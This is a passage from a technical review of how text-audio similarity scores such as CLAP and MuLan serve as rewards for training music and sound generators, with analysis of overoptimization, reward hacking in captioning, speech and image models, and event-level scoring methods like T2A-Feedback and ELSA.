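The reward for adherence is the segment-averaged MuLan score, and the reward for sound quality is a rating from 1 to 5 that another model predicts. To train that model, three people rated only the acoustic quality, not the music, of each clip in a set of real and generated audio. The quality reward averages the model's predictions for the first and last 20 seconds of a piece.

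They trained separate models on each reward and on both together. They also trained one on a model of user preferences:

| Reward | MuLan score | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (MusicLM) | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| MuLan | 0.71 | 4.1 |
| Quality | 0.61 | 4.6 |
| MuLan and quality | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| User preferences | 0.55 | 4.0 |

Training on the MuLan reward alone raised the MuLan score from 0.58 to 0.71. It also raised predicted quality by 0.6, more than half the gain from training on the quality reward. MuLan may somewhat favor cleaner recordings, perhaps because of the music videos it learned from. Training on the quality reward alone raised the MuLan score by only 0.03. Combining the two rewards kept the full gain in MuLan score and most of the gain in quality.

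In the listening test, experienced listeners compared pairs of pieces for 101 prompts, with three listeners per comparison. They preferred the model trained on both rewards to MusicLM in 65% of comparisons, or 83% excluding ties. They preferred MusicLM in 12.9%, and the rest were ties.

That result doesn't show how much adherence improved, because listeners gave each piece a single rating that covered adherence, acoustic quality and general appeal. Better sound quality might account for much of the 83%. Listeners never heard the model trained on MuLan alone, so no listening test covered the rise from 0.58 to 0.71.

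The model trained on user preferences gives some reason to suspect this. Users of a public demo received two clips for each prompt and could mark the one they preferred, which produced 300,000 pairs. Cideron and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, then trained MusicLM on its scores. The new generator beat MusicLM in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties, and performed about as well as the MuLan-and-quality model. Both averaged 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for MusicLM, although their MuLan scores were 0.71 and 0.55.

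A large improvement in listener preference therefore doesn't require a higher MuLan score, though a higher score may still help in combination with other rewards. The best model was trained first on MuLan and quality rewards and then on user preferences. It averaged 3.82 and won 87% of comparisons against MusicLM.

MuLan scores also predicted individual choices poorly. In the 15,000 test pairs, users chose the clip with the higher MuLan score 51.6% of the time, barely more than chance. The quality score did slightly better at 53.3%, and the reward model trained on user choices reached 60%. Removing the prompt from that model's input hardly affected its accuracy.

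A developer who wants music that people prefer can't rely on MuLan alone. MuLan may still be useful for measuring adherence despite these figures, because the demo didn't ask users which clip matched the prompt better, and both clips may often have matched it well enough.

### CLAP as one of several music rewards

Developers have also used CLAP as a reward for music. *DRAGON* (2025) describes a method that can train a music generator on CLAPScore using only prompts, and reports that this improved overall quality. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested CLAP alone and with two other rewards, so they give a more detailed account of what it adds.

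MR-FlowDPO uses three rewards. The text reward is the CLAPScore from a LAION checkpoint trained partly on music, and the second reward is a model's prediction of production quality. The third is meant to capture musical consistency and uses HuBERT, a speech model that Ziv and colleagues retrained on music. This score is higher when HuBERT's output at each moment clearly fits one of 1,024 learned sound categories. Audio with very high scores was often silence or noise, so Ziv and colleagues set an upper limit on the score.

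To make preference pairs, they generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. The preferred clip had to beat the rejected clip on all three rewards, so that no pair would favor a closer match to the text at the expense of sound quality, at least as the automatic scores measure them. The gap between the two clips also had to be in the top 5% on at least one reward and above the median on the other two. For each reward, they selected 30,000 pairs in which that reward had the top-5% gap.

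They also put the reward values into the text prompt during training, then set them near the top of the range when generating music. In the full model, this raised CLAPScore from 0.35 to 0.37 and improved the other measures.

The test of separate rewards used a generator with 400 million parameters and 1,000 instrumental tracks similar to its training data. Tempo variation is the spread of the estimated beats per minute across short sections of a clip, so a lower value means a steadier rhythm:

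| Rewards | CLAPScore | Production quality | Tempo variation | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 7.58 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| CLAP | 0.38 | 7.80 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| CLAP and quality | 0.35 | 8.33 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three | 0.37 | 8.26 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

Training with the CLAP reward alone gave the largest gain in CLAPScore and a small gain in predicted quality, but it made the rhythm less steady and worsened FAD, which measures how far the output is from real recordings. Adding the other two rewards kept most of the CLAPScore gain and made the rhythm much steadier, but worsened FAD further.

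The CLAPScore gain didn't carry over to MusicCaps, a more varied collection of music captions. After training, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.28 for the full version of the 400-million-parameter model and from 0.29 to 0.27 for a larger model, MelodyFlow-1B.

Listeners judged the clips differently. Ziv and colleagues had five people compare each pair of clips for 100 MusicCaps prompts, with a separate question about how well the clips matched the text. On that question, the smaller model's net win rate (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) over its untrained version was 24 ± 12 points. The larger model's was only 2 ± 9 points.

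For the smaller model, CLAPScore fell slightly, although listeners judged its audio a better match to the text. The prompt sets differed, because CLAPScore was measured on all of MusicCaps and the listening test left out prompts that mention vocals or poor sound. Better audio quality might also have made listeners rate the text match more generously. The larger model's results are some evidence against that, since it had a net win rate of 43 points on audio quality but almost no gain on text match.

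Neither listening test included a model trained on CLAP alone, so it is unclear, as with MusicRL, how much of the improvement came from the text reward. But listeners judged text match separately, so the smaller model's result is better evidence about how well the model follows the text than MusicRL's win rates are.

Ziv and colleagues also compared 32,000 of their automatic pairs with 32,000 pairs labeled by people. Training on either set raised CLAPScore from 0.34 to 0.36, and predicted production quality was 7.90 with the automatic pairs and 7.80 with the human-labeled ones. The automatic pairs were selected using these same scores, so the comparison favors them. A listening test would be needed to show that they are an adequate substitute for human judgments.

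CLAPScore can also rise when a generator is trained on a different reward. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) describes training a music generator with a learned ranker of human preferences. On 100 prompts, CLAPScore rose from 0.230 to 0.262 after a first stage of fine-tuning and to 0.290 after a second. Developers who train on another reward can still use CLAPScore as a partly independent check.

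## How training raises the score without improving the match

A similarity score can rise in training much faster than the match between sound and prompt, for three reasons. First, selecting clips with high scores favors clips whose scores are too high by chance, along with good clips. Second, the score may not reflect something the prompt asks for, so clips can leave it out without lowering the score. Third, training may push a generator towards audio unlike anything in the encoders' training data, where a score can be high for no reason a listener would recognize. Simple arithmetic can show the first effect, but the other two need experiments.

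### Selection picks errors too

Take the clips one generator makes for one prompt, and measure both their scores and their true match in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, a clip with score s has an expected match of rs. Let $m_N$ be the average value of the highest of N scores. Keeping the top-scoring clip then improves the match by

$$\text{gain in match} = r\,m_N$$

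For 16 clips, $m_N$ is 1.77. At a correlation of 0.47, the figure for the best LAION checkpoint on PAM, the score rises by 1.77 standard deviations and the match by only 0.83. (The 0.47 comes from clips for many different prompts, so the right value for one prompt could be higher or lower.)

The rest of the rise is error. One can write the score as

$$s = r\,y + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

where y is the true match and e is an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The improved match contributes 0.47 × 0.83 = 0.39 to the score, and error contributes the other 1.38. So 78% of the rise is error, and this share, $1-r^2$, is the same for any N.

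In this model, selection inflates the score but never does harm, because the match keeps improving as N grows. Real scores may behave worse at the extremes. A correlation mostly reflects ordinary clips, and says little about the rare ones with the very highest scores. Suppose that one clip in 100 has a fault that puts its score above every normal clip's, and that these faulty clips match the prompt no better than average. The table compares this with the normal model:

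| Clips per prompt | Gain in score, normal model | Gain in match, normal model | Gain in match, 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.18 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.52 | 0.00 |

Among 1,000 clips, at least one is almost certain to be faulty, and a faulty clip will get the highest score. A listening study of 500 clips would include about five faulty ones, and it could easily include none if the fault affected one clip in 1,000. A score can therefore correlate well with listeners' ratings and still fail when it is used to select the top clip from many.

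Training can be worse than best-of-N selection here because training on the winners makes the faults more common in the next round. Best-of-N selection leaves their frequency at one in 100.

### GRPO magnifies small differences

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so rewards of 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42 become advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If most of the variation in the score is error, a gap of 0.01 is probably very weak evidence of which clip matches better.

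The problem grows as training succeeds. Suppose the correlation between score and match within a group starts at 0.47. If the generator becomes more consistent, so that its clips differ half as much in how well they match the prompt, and the score's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.26. If the differences in match shrink to a quarter, it falls to 0.13, and the score orders only about 54% of pairs correctly. The advantages still have a standard deviation of 1, so the updates don't get weaker as they become less informative.

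Larger groups allow larger advantages for a single clip. In a group of 24, the size Li and colleagues used, a clip that beats 23 tied clips gets an advantage of $\sqrt{23}$, or about 4.8, however small its lead.

Unpredictable errors should mostly cancel over many prompts, so their cost is mainly wasted training and some aimless drift. Consistent errors do more damage.

### When the score ignores part of the prompt

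Errors that always favor the same kind of clip often come from blind spots. For "a dog barks, then a car starts", a clip with one loud, typical bark can outscore a clip with both events in order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three coordinates describe the dog, the car and everything else in the clip, and that all vectors have length 1:

| | Dog | Car | Everything else | Similarity to the prompt |
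|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | |
| Loud bark, no car | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Faint bark, then an unusual engine | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The missing car lowers the first clip's score less than the very clear bark raises it. None of the coordinates represents order, so reversing the events in the second clip would not change its score. Training on this score would favor louder and more typical barks for every similar prompt.

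The clearest demonstration with CLAP comes from captioning, where the audio is fixed and a model writes the text. Ahn, Byun and colleagues, in *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback* (2025), trained a captioner with reinforcement learning on the similarity between each clip and its caption. They then added a penalty of 0.1 for every repeated word, along with limits on the reward, and finally feedback from a language model. The results on AudioCaps were:

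| Training | Captions with fluency errors | Similarity to human captions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no reward | 1.8% | 0.569 |
| CLAP reward | 83.2% | 0.477 |
| CLAP reward with penalty and limits | 8.3% | 0.555 |
| The same, with language-model feedback | 2.6% | 0.560 |

When CLAP was the only reward, the captions became much less fluent and less similar to what people wrote about the same clips. Grammar barely affects CLAP scores, so repeating a useful word doesn't lower the score. The penalty probably caused most of the recovery, but the limits on the reward changed at the same time, so the test doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

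This is strong evidence that a model can exploit CLAP, with two reservations. Ahn and colleagues don't report how much the CLAP reward rose, and captioners can also exploit rewards that don't use embeddings. Training on CIDEr, which counts phrases shared with human captions, produced fluency errors in 41% of AudioCaps captions. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) lists repeated words and overlong captions as known ways to inflate a learned reward.

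A sound generator might raise its CLAP score by repeating sounds. Because CLAP averages over time, extra barks could raise the score for a prompt that asks for only one. This is a guess based on how the encoder works, and no one seems to have measured it in a trained generator.

### Audio unlike the training data

An encoder gives every input a score, including inputs unlike anything it was trained on. The scores for such inputs are largely accidental, and some will be high.

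The best demonstration comes from speech. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same speech generator, each on a different automatic quality score, for 300 steps with 16 samples per prompt. They kept the version of each copy with the highest reward. Thirty people then made 300 comparisons between the results, and the researchers used these to compute Elo ratings, as in chess.

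One of the rewards was SCOREQ, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings of speech. Training brought the SCOREQ score close to its best possible value, but the speech degenerated into padding. A separate predictor's rating fell from 4.51 to 1.26, and the Elo rating fell from 2098 to 1675. On the usual Elo scale, the Elo gap means listeners would prefer the trained model to the starting model about 8% of the time. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

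Before this training, SCOREQ looked like the best choice. Of the individual predictors Asonitis and colleagues tested, it agreed most often with listeners on five of six collections of human judgments. Distill-MOS agreed less often on all five, yet training with it as the reward left the Elo rating at 2115, about where it started. Agreement with listeners on existing clips evidently doesn't show how a score will behave on the clips that training produces.

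Some scores do handle strange inputs sensibly. *TuneJury* (2026) describes a model of listeners' musical preferences and tests it on artificial sounds. White noise scored more than 3 points below real music, which averaged −0.18, and playing music backwards lowered the average from −0.10 to −0.74. But noise scored closer to music when more of its energy was at low frequencies, so the score partly reflects the overall balance of frequencies. A few handmade sounds are also a much easier test than thousands of training steps, which can produce sounds that nobody thought to test.

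None of the studies that trained sound or music generators with CLAP or MuLan scores as rewards seems to report a collapse into noise. Such a collapse is plausible with these encoders, but the demonstrations so far involve other scores.

### Evidence from sound and music generators

No published study of sound or music generation seems to plot listeners' ratings against the amount of optimization in enough detail to show a peak. The closest for CLAP is the TangoFlux listening test, which has ratings after zero, one and five rounds of training. Relevance ratings were still rising at the end, though more slowly than CLAPScore.

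Several papers mention reward hacking, but their evidence is weaker than the term suggests. In *SCORE*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe "verifier hacking", a loss of performance from relying too heavily on one reward. They generated several clips per prompt with the open model EzAudio and kept the one with the highest reward. As a check, they asked the audio-language model Audio Flamingo 3 whether each clip contained what the prompt described.

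Jung and colleagues' example of verifier hacking involves a reward for sound quality. Selecting on that reward raised CLAPScore from 0.65 to 0.67 but lowered the judge's score from 90.05% to 89.49%. The standard deviation across three runs was about 0.5 points for each of these judge scores, so the drop could easily be chance. Selecting on CLAP instead raised CLAPScore to 0.72 and the judge's score to 91.57%, with a standard deviation of 1.36. If anything, these results are mild evidence that a moderate amount of selection with CLAP helps.

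Li and colleagues also warn that reward hacking can easily occur when the noise they add during generation is at a level of 0.9. The evaluation score at that level was 0.732, compared with 0.737 at the best level, 0.7, and they give no listening results or examples. The warning could still be right, because heavy noise might leave audible residue in the clips and make the reward less accurate.

A direct test of CLAP as a GRPO reward showed no sign of overoptimization. After training, a judge's yes-probability score rose from 0.651 to 0.711, and predicted production quality rose from 5.92 to 6.06. These results make a quick collapse under CLAP less likely, but they don't rule out a later decline.

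MusicRL gives better evidence of overoptimization, but not for the MuLan reward. When Cideron and colleagues trained on predicted sound quality alone, scores from their user preference model began to fall after 10,000 steps. Training on the preference model itself led to overoptimization sooner, after fewer than 2,000 steps by their estimate, and training too long could drastically reduce the MuLan score. They chose checkpoints partly by listening. For the combined MuLan and quality reward, they used the checkpoint at 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so listeners in the main test didn't hear music from later checkpoints.

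Training on CLAP rankings can also raise the CLAP score while lowering sound quality. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained MusicGen-small with DPO on clips ranked by CLAP. CLAPScore rose by 0.013, from about 0.23, and predicted musicians' ratings rose slightly, but the score from Audiobox-Aesthetics, a predictor of audio quality, fell by 0.187 from about 6.5. Ranking the clips by Audiobox instead raised the Audiobox score by 0.584 and lowered CLAPScore by 0.019. When they repeated the CLAP experiment on a larger generator, ACE-Step, the scores barely changed, and CLAPScore fell by 0.004.

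These results show a trade-off between two automatic scores, but they don't show that the audio matches the prompt less well. When CLAP is one of several rewards, it can also be the score that falls. *AV-GRPO* (2026) reports that when a generator was trained on CLAP, sound quality and synchronization with video, its CLAPScore tended to fall as the other two scores rose.

Wang, Yang and colleagues report the closest result to an overoptimization curve for a musical prompt. They trained ACE-Step to include requested instruments, with an audio-language model as the judge, and checked the results with a separate instrument detector. The detector's score rose from 0.414 to 0.443 after 20 updates, then fell to 0.402 after 30, while the judge's score kept rising.

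Reward hacking of the judge may explain only part of that fall. In a parallel run that used the detector's score as the reward, the score also peaked after 20 updates, at 0.592, and fell to 0.538 after 30. Exploiting the detector would have raised its score, so the training was probably unstable as well.

*DRAGON* compares a music generator trained on predicted aesthetics with its starting model. The trained model won 85.2% of comparisons when the aesthetics predictor judged them, but only 60.2% when 21 people listened to five-second excerpts. Some of this gap is expected, because people disagree with each other and noisy choices pull any win rate towards 50%. But a version trained on FAD won 78.3% by the predictor and 61.0% with listeners, so the extra gain in predicted aesthetics seems to have made little difference to listeners.

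*SMART* (2025) studies music represented as notes instead of audio. Training for 1,000 iterations instead of 200, and then removing the penalty for drifting from the original model, raised the aesthetic reward further but made the pieces more alike. A reward that scores one clip at a time can't detect this loss of variety, since each clip may still sound fine by itself.

### Evidence from image generators

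Image research has training curves that audio research lacks, although these curves compare the reward with other automatic scores more often than with human judgments. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) recount scattered early reports that DRaFT, a method used with rewards built on CLIP (the image counterpart of CLAP), sometimes reduced variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. Other researchers suspected that such methods were especially vulnerable because they use the reward's gradient, which shows directly how to change an image to raise its score. DPO and GRPO use only the scores of finished outputs, so they may take longer to find strange inputs that score well.

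Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards, including HPS (a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences), an object detector, and a language model that judged whether an image matched its prompt. Each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS made colors more vivid but lowered scores for getting the right objects in the right places, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the object detector or the language model led to simpler scenes and lower aesthetic scores.

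All of the trained models also produced distorted or duplicated objects. To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such flaws. HPS preferred the clean image in 53% of pairs, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202, so these rewards could do almost nothing to discourage the flaws.

The effect of a reward also depends on the starting model. On WISE, a benchmark that scores images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, training a 1B model on HPS improved all three scores, with consistency rising from 0.242 to 0.296. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* repeats the test with a stronger 7B model. Aesthetics still improved, but consistency fell from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475. Training on CLAP could likewise make a stronger generator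 worse at following prompts, since CLAP's agreement with listeners was lowest on clips from Tango 2, the better of the generators in that comparison.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, plot a training reward against a separate "gold" score throughout training. The gold score averages three models of image quality. In these runs they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for generators that turn noise into an image step by step:

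| Reward | Steps | Reward, before and after | Gold score after training (1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (objects, colors and positions) | 1,860 | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Text rendering | 480 | 0.58 to 0.94 | 0.88 |
| PickScore (predicted preference) | 1,020 | 21.5 to 23.1 | 1.16 |

For GenEval and text rendering, the reward kept rising while the gold score fell. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that the model trained on PickScore drew distorted bodies and nearly the same face for every random seed. The gold score in the table doesn't reflect these faults, probably because its component models resemble PickScore and judge one image at a time. A separate automatic score is less useful as a check when it misses the same faults as the reward.

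They trace part of the problem to a safety limit that doesn't work properly. GRPO compares the probability of each generation step under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it. When a high-scoring output becomes too much more likely, the limit is supposed to stop the update. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two probabilities at step t, its logarithm averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \rho_t] = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

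Here $\Delta\mu_t$ is the change in the model's prediction for the next step, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $\Delta t$ is the step size. The average is always negative once the model has changed, so the ratio is usually below 1 and rarely reaches the upper limit. In the Flow-GRPO run examined, this limit never stopped an update towards a high-scoring image.

This flaw should carry over to audio, because Li and colleagues use the same method with the same kind of generation steps. Their generator may be better protected, because they penalize drift from the starting model, unlike the image runs above. The arithmetic of selection applies to any medium, and the music results suggest that narrow gains and a loss of variety also carry over.

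The declines probably won't come at the same point in audio training, because their timing depends on the learning rate, the group size and the drift penalty as well as on the reward. A collapse after 1,200 steps with HPS is therefore little help in predicting when training on CLAP would go wrong. The flaws will also differ. A sound generator can get the order or duration of events wrong in ways that aren't possible in a still image, and an extra limb has no obvious equivalent in a recording of rain.

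## Scoring each sound event and its timing separately

With a single cosine similarity for the whole clip, a very clear bark can make up for a missing car. One remedy is to score each sound in the prompt separately, then check when each one starts. In *T2A-Feedback*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built automatic scores that work this way and used them to train a generator.

### From one prompt to two scores

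Suppose the prompt is "a dog barks, then a car starts, then a horn sounds". A language model splits it into three short event descriptions. For each description, a separation model called AudioSep tries to extract a track containing only that sound from the clip. CLAP compares each track with its description, and the lowest cosine similarity becomes the event occurrence score. If the dog, car and horn tracks score 0.52, 0.31 and 0.44, the clip gets 0.31, and making the bark clearer wouldn't raise that score.

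The event sequence score uses the same tracks. The software scales each track's loudness to between 0 and 1 and treats the period above a threshold, 0.3 by default, as the event's duration. It then uses Kendall's tau to compare the order in which the events start with their order in the text.

If the dog starts at 0.5 seconds, the horn at 3.1 and the car at 5.4, the car and horn are the wrong way round, so tau is 1/3. The formula in the paper has twice the usual denominator:

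$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)}$$

The denominator here is 6 because it includes each pair in both directions. C and D must include both directions too, which again gives (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. Counting each pair once but dividing by $n(n-1)$ gives 1/6 for this clip and only 1/2 for a perfect one.

### Tests on missing and misplaced sounds

To test the occurrence score, Wang and colleagues took real recordings and added a random event to each caption. A score passes if it is higher for the original caption than for the altered one. They compared their score with CLAP and with PANNs, a model that labels the sounds in a clip:

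| Score | AudioCaps | Clotho | MusicCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, whole caption | 77.5% | 86.4% | 69.4% |
| PANNs | 82.0% | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Event scores, average | 89.3% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| Event scores, lowest | 90.9% | 90.4% | 99.8% |

By construction, this test favors scoring a caption by its lowest event score. If the scores for the original events stay the same, adding an event can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. The altered caption can therefore never score higher than the original, though it ties when the added event scores higher than the weakest real one.

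The average is a fairer check because adding an event raises it only if the new event scores above the others' average. It still beats CLAP by almost 12 points on AudioCaps, so most of the advantage seems to come from scoring events separately.

When a reward compares several clips for one caption, the minimum can fail to reflect a missing sound, because other sounds get low cosines even when they are present. Suppose rain always scores about 0.22, while thunder scores 0.45 when it occurs and 0.25 when it doesn't. The minimum is about 0.22 with or without the thunder. Subtracting each event's average over all the clips for that caption before taking the minimum would probably fix this.

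For order, Wang and colleagues used 450 two-event clips and 200 three-event clips, and reversed the order of events in each description. They also labeled the order in 100 generated clips by hand and correlated those labels with the scores. The grounding model in the table is a network that finds the parts of a clip matching a phrase:

| Method | Accuracy, two events | Accuracy, three events | Correlation with human labels |
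|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 49.6% | 53.7% | – |
| Grounding model | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.30 |
| Sequence score, threshold 0.1 | 79.6% | 54.2% | 0.43 |
| Sequence score, threshold 0.3 | 79.1% | 57.6% | 0.52 |
| Sequence score, threshold 0.5 | 78.0% | 56.7% | 0.52 |

With two events, the sequence score is a large improvement on CLAP, which can't detect the reversal. With three, it is only slightly better than guessing. Three events should make this test easier, because reversing the description changes the order of all three pairs and the score passes if it gets two of them right. If it were right on 79% of pairs and its errors were independent, it would pass 89% of the time. Under the same assumption, the observed pass rate of 57.6% corresponds to being right on about 55% of pairs.

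The correlation of 0.52 is more relevant to training because it comes from generated clips. With 100 clips, though, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.65, and Wang and colleagues chose the threshold using these same results.

### Where the pipeline goes wrong

Separation is one likely cause of the drop with three events. *Separate Anything You Describe* (2023), which introduced AudioSep, tests the model with descriptions of sounds that aren't in the recording. The model should ideally return silence, but it tends to suppress parts of the signal at random and let the rest through. If a clip has barking but no car, its "car" track may therefore contain some of the barking.

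The occurrence score can often handle this, since barking doesn't match "a car starts" very well. The sequence score is less reliable here. If the software scales each track by its own peak, as the description suggests, even a faint residue has a peak of 1 and gets a starting time, so a missing car can be counted as one in the right place in the sequence.

AudioSep also uses a LAION-CLAP text encoder to encode the description. If the encoder misrepresents a phrase, the separator may extract the wrong sound, and the scorer may then give that sound a high score.

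The separator can also make the opposite error and remove part of a sound that is present. In listening tests for a newer separator, described in *SAM Audio* (2025), listeners separately rate how much of the requested sound survives. A developer could use such ratings to find which sounds a separator tends to lose, and therefore which clips the occurrence score will wrongly penalize.

Checking which sounds are present before scoring their order would help. *Context-Aware Query Refinement for Target Sound Extraction* (2025) describes a separator that first estimates which requested sounds are in the mixture and drops the others from the request. A scorer could do the same and calculate tau only for the sounds it finds, so that missing sounds lower only the occurrence score.

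The loudness threshold causes a different kind of error. If a train gets steadily louder over ten seconds and a whistle blows at two seconds, a threshold of 0.3 puts the train's start at three seconds, after the whistle. A threshold of 0.1 would put it at one second, which gives the correct order, but would also pick up more leakage from other sounds, so no single threshold suits both a sound that builds slowly and a noisy track.

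Overlapping sounds are harder to separate, and they don't always have an order. In "rain falls while a dog barks, then a car starts", only two of the three pairs of sounds have a required order. If the formula counts the rain and the dog as neither right nor wrong but keeps that pair in the denominator, a perfect clip scores 2/3. This doesn't affect comparisons between clips for the same prompt, but it lowers averages over many prompts.

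### Training a generator on the scores

Wang and colleagues used the scores to build a preference dataset, also called T2A-Feedback. It has 41,627 captions, of which 37,858 come from AudioCaps. A language model wrote the other 3,769 by combining events from AudioCaps in an explicit order. Three generators (Make-an-Audio 2, AudioLDM 2 and Tango 2) each made two clips per caption, for a total of 249,762 clips.

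They ranked the six clips for each caption by combining rankings for occurrence, sequence and sound quality. The quality score comes from a small predictor trained on human ratings. On 100 new clips, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with people's labels.

They then trained Make-an-Audio 2 on these preferences, either by fine-tuning on the winners alone or with DPO. For comparison, they did the same with Audio-Alpaca, the dataset behind Tango 2. These are the results on AudioCaps:

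| Training | FAD | KL | Occurrence | Sequence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82 | 1.44 | 42.05 | 0.53 | 2.33 |
| Audio-Alpaca, winners only | 1.93 | 1.29 | 44.85 | 0.53 | 2.45 |
| Audio-Alpaca, DPO | 3.20 | 1.24 | 44.42 | 0.55 | 2.14 |
| T2A-Feedback, winners only | 2.29 | 1.33 | 45.53 | 0.51 | 2.50 |
| T2A-Feedback, DPO | 2.64 | 1.31 | 49.58 | 0.57 | 2.57 |

DPO on T2A-Feedback gave the best result on all three new scores, which is unsurprising because those scores were used to rank the training clips. KL, which was not used in the ranking, improved more with training on Audio-Alpaca. FAD got worse with every kind of training.

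The sequence score rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. Most AudioCaps captions describe too few events for this score to measure much about their order. About 17% describe a single event, which has no order, and 44% describe two, which can only be in the right order or the wrong one.

AudioCaps captions average about ten words, so Wang and colleagues also created a harder test, T2A-EpicBench. Its 100 short stories average 54.8 words and 4.2 events. One describes a beach with waves, a seagull, laughing children and a distant drum. They wrote ten of the stories by hand, had a language model write the rest from those examples, and checked them all.

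On this test, they compared each trained model with the original, using both the automatic scores and two human judges. Each cell gives the trained model's win rate by the automatic score, then by the judges:

| Training | Occurrence | Sequence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Alpaca, winners only | 53% / 57% | 51% / 54% | 42% / 53% |
| Audio-Alpaca, DPO | 55% / 65% | 52% / 64% | 49% / 59% |
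| T2A-Feedback, winners only | 52% / 61% | 52% / 57% | 54% / 61% |
| T2A-Feedback, DPO | 58% / 68% | 64% / 62% | 52% / 68% |

The judges preferred the trained model in every comparison, which is good evidence that training on these preferences helps, even on prompts much longer than the training captions. But they disagreed with the automatic sequence score about which dataset improved the order of events more. By that score, DPO on T2A-Feedback beat the original model 64% of the time, and DPO on Audio-Alpaca 52%. The judges put Audio-Alpaca slightly ahead, at 64% against 62%.

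In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the trained model had a higher win rate under the judges than under the automatic score. The exception was the sequence score after DPO on T2A-Feedback, where the automatic win rate was higher. This would be expected if training had inflated the score somewhat, but with 100 prompts each win rate is uncertain by about plus or minus five points. Where the judges' win rate was higher, they may have found it easier to hear the right order in cleaner audio.

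Some of the improvement might come from copying a better generator. Before training, Make-an-Audio 2 had an average occurrence score of 14.21 on T2A-EpicBench, compared with 19.42 for Tango 2, which made a third of the training clips. After DPO, Make-an-Audio 2 reached 19.96. Repeating DPO with the same scores but only Make-an-Audio 2's own clips would show how much the scores contribute by themselves.

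### ELSA

A more recent score compares every track with every description. Suzuki, Tokura and colleagues (2026), in *ELSA*, also use a language model to list the events and a separator (SAM Audio) to extract them. They compute cosines with the version of CLAP fine-tuned on human ratings in *Human-CLAP*. If $f_{ij}$ is the cosine between description i and track j, and there are M events, the recall is

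$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\left(\max_j f_{ij} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j f_{ij}\right)$$

The precision P is the same with descriptions and tracks exchanged. These terms are high when each description fits one track much better than the others. The final score combines them with the ordinary cosine for the whole clip and prompt, $y_c$:

$$y = 0.4^M\, y_c + (1 - 0.4^M)\,\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The whole-clip cosine has a weight of 0.16 for two events and 0.06 for three. Here is an example with invented cosines, where the second clip has no car and its "car" track contains leaked barking:

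| | Both sounds: dog track | Both sounds: car track | No car: dog track | No car: "car" track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog barking" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "car starting" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the first clip, P and R are both 0.20. With a whole-clip cosine of 0.50, the score is 0.25. For the second clip, neither track fits "car starting", so R falls to 0.025. With a whole-clip cosine of 0.45, the score is 0.11.

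When a prompt has only one event, the maximum equals the average, so P and R are both zero and the last fraction is 0/0. If the software treats that fraction as zero, ELSA ranks clips for that prompt exactly as the whole-clip cosine does.

ELSA doesn't use starting times, as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge, so reversing the dog and the car should hardly change the cosines between tracks and descriptions. Its tau is 0.139 with RELATE's order ratings (LAION-CLAP's is 0.102) and 0.267 with the presence ratings (LAION-CLAP's is 0.129). On CompA's order items, ELSA chose the right clips for both captions 15.5% of the time, which is better than the tested CLAP models but below chance.

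Suzuki and colleagues report that ELSA follows overall relevance ratings much more closely than CLAPScore does. Lin and colleagues later tested both and found almost the same correlations for ELSA but much higher ones for CLAPScore. The table gives the rank correlations, with LAION-CLAP as the encoder for CLAPScore:

| Ratings | ELSA (Suzuki) | ELSA (Lin) | CLAPScore (Suzuki) | CLAPScore (Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
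| PAM | 0.465 | 0.467 | 0.221 | 0.488 |
| Clotho | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.247 | 0.378 |
| RELATE | 0.379 | 0.377 | 0.183 | 0.411 |
| XACLE | – | 0.371 | – | 0.398 |

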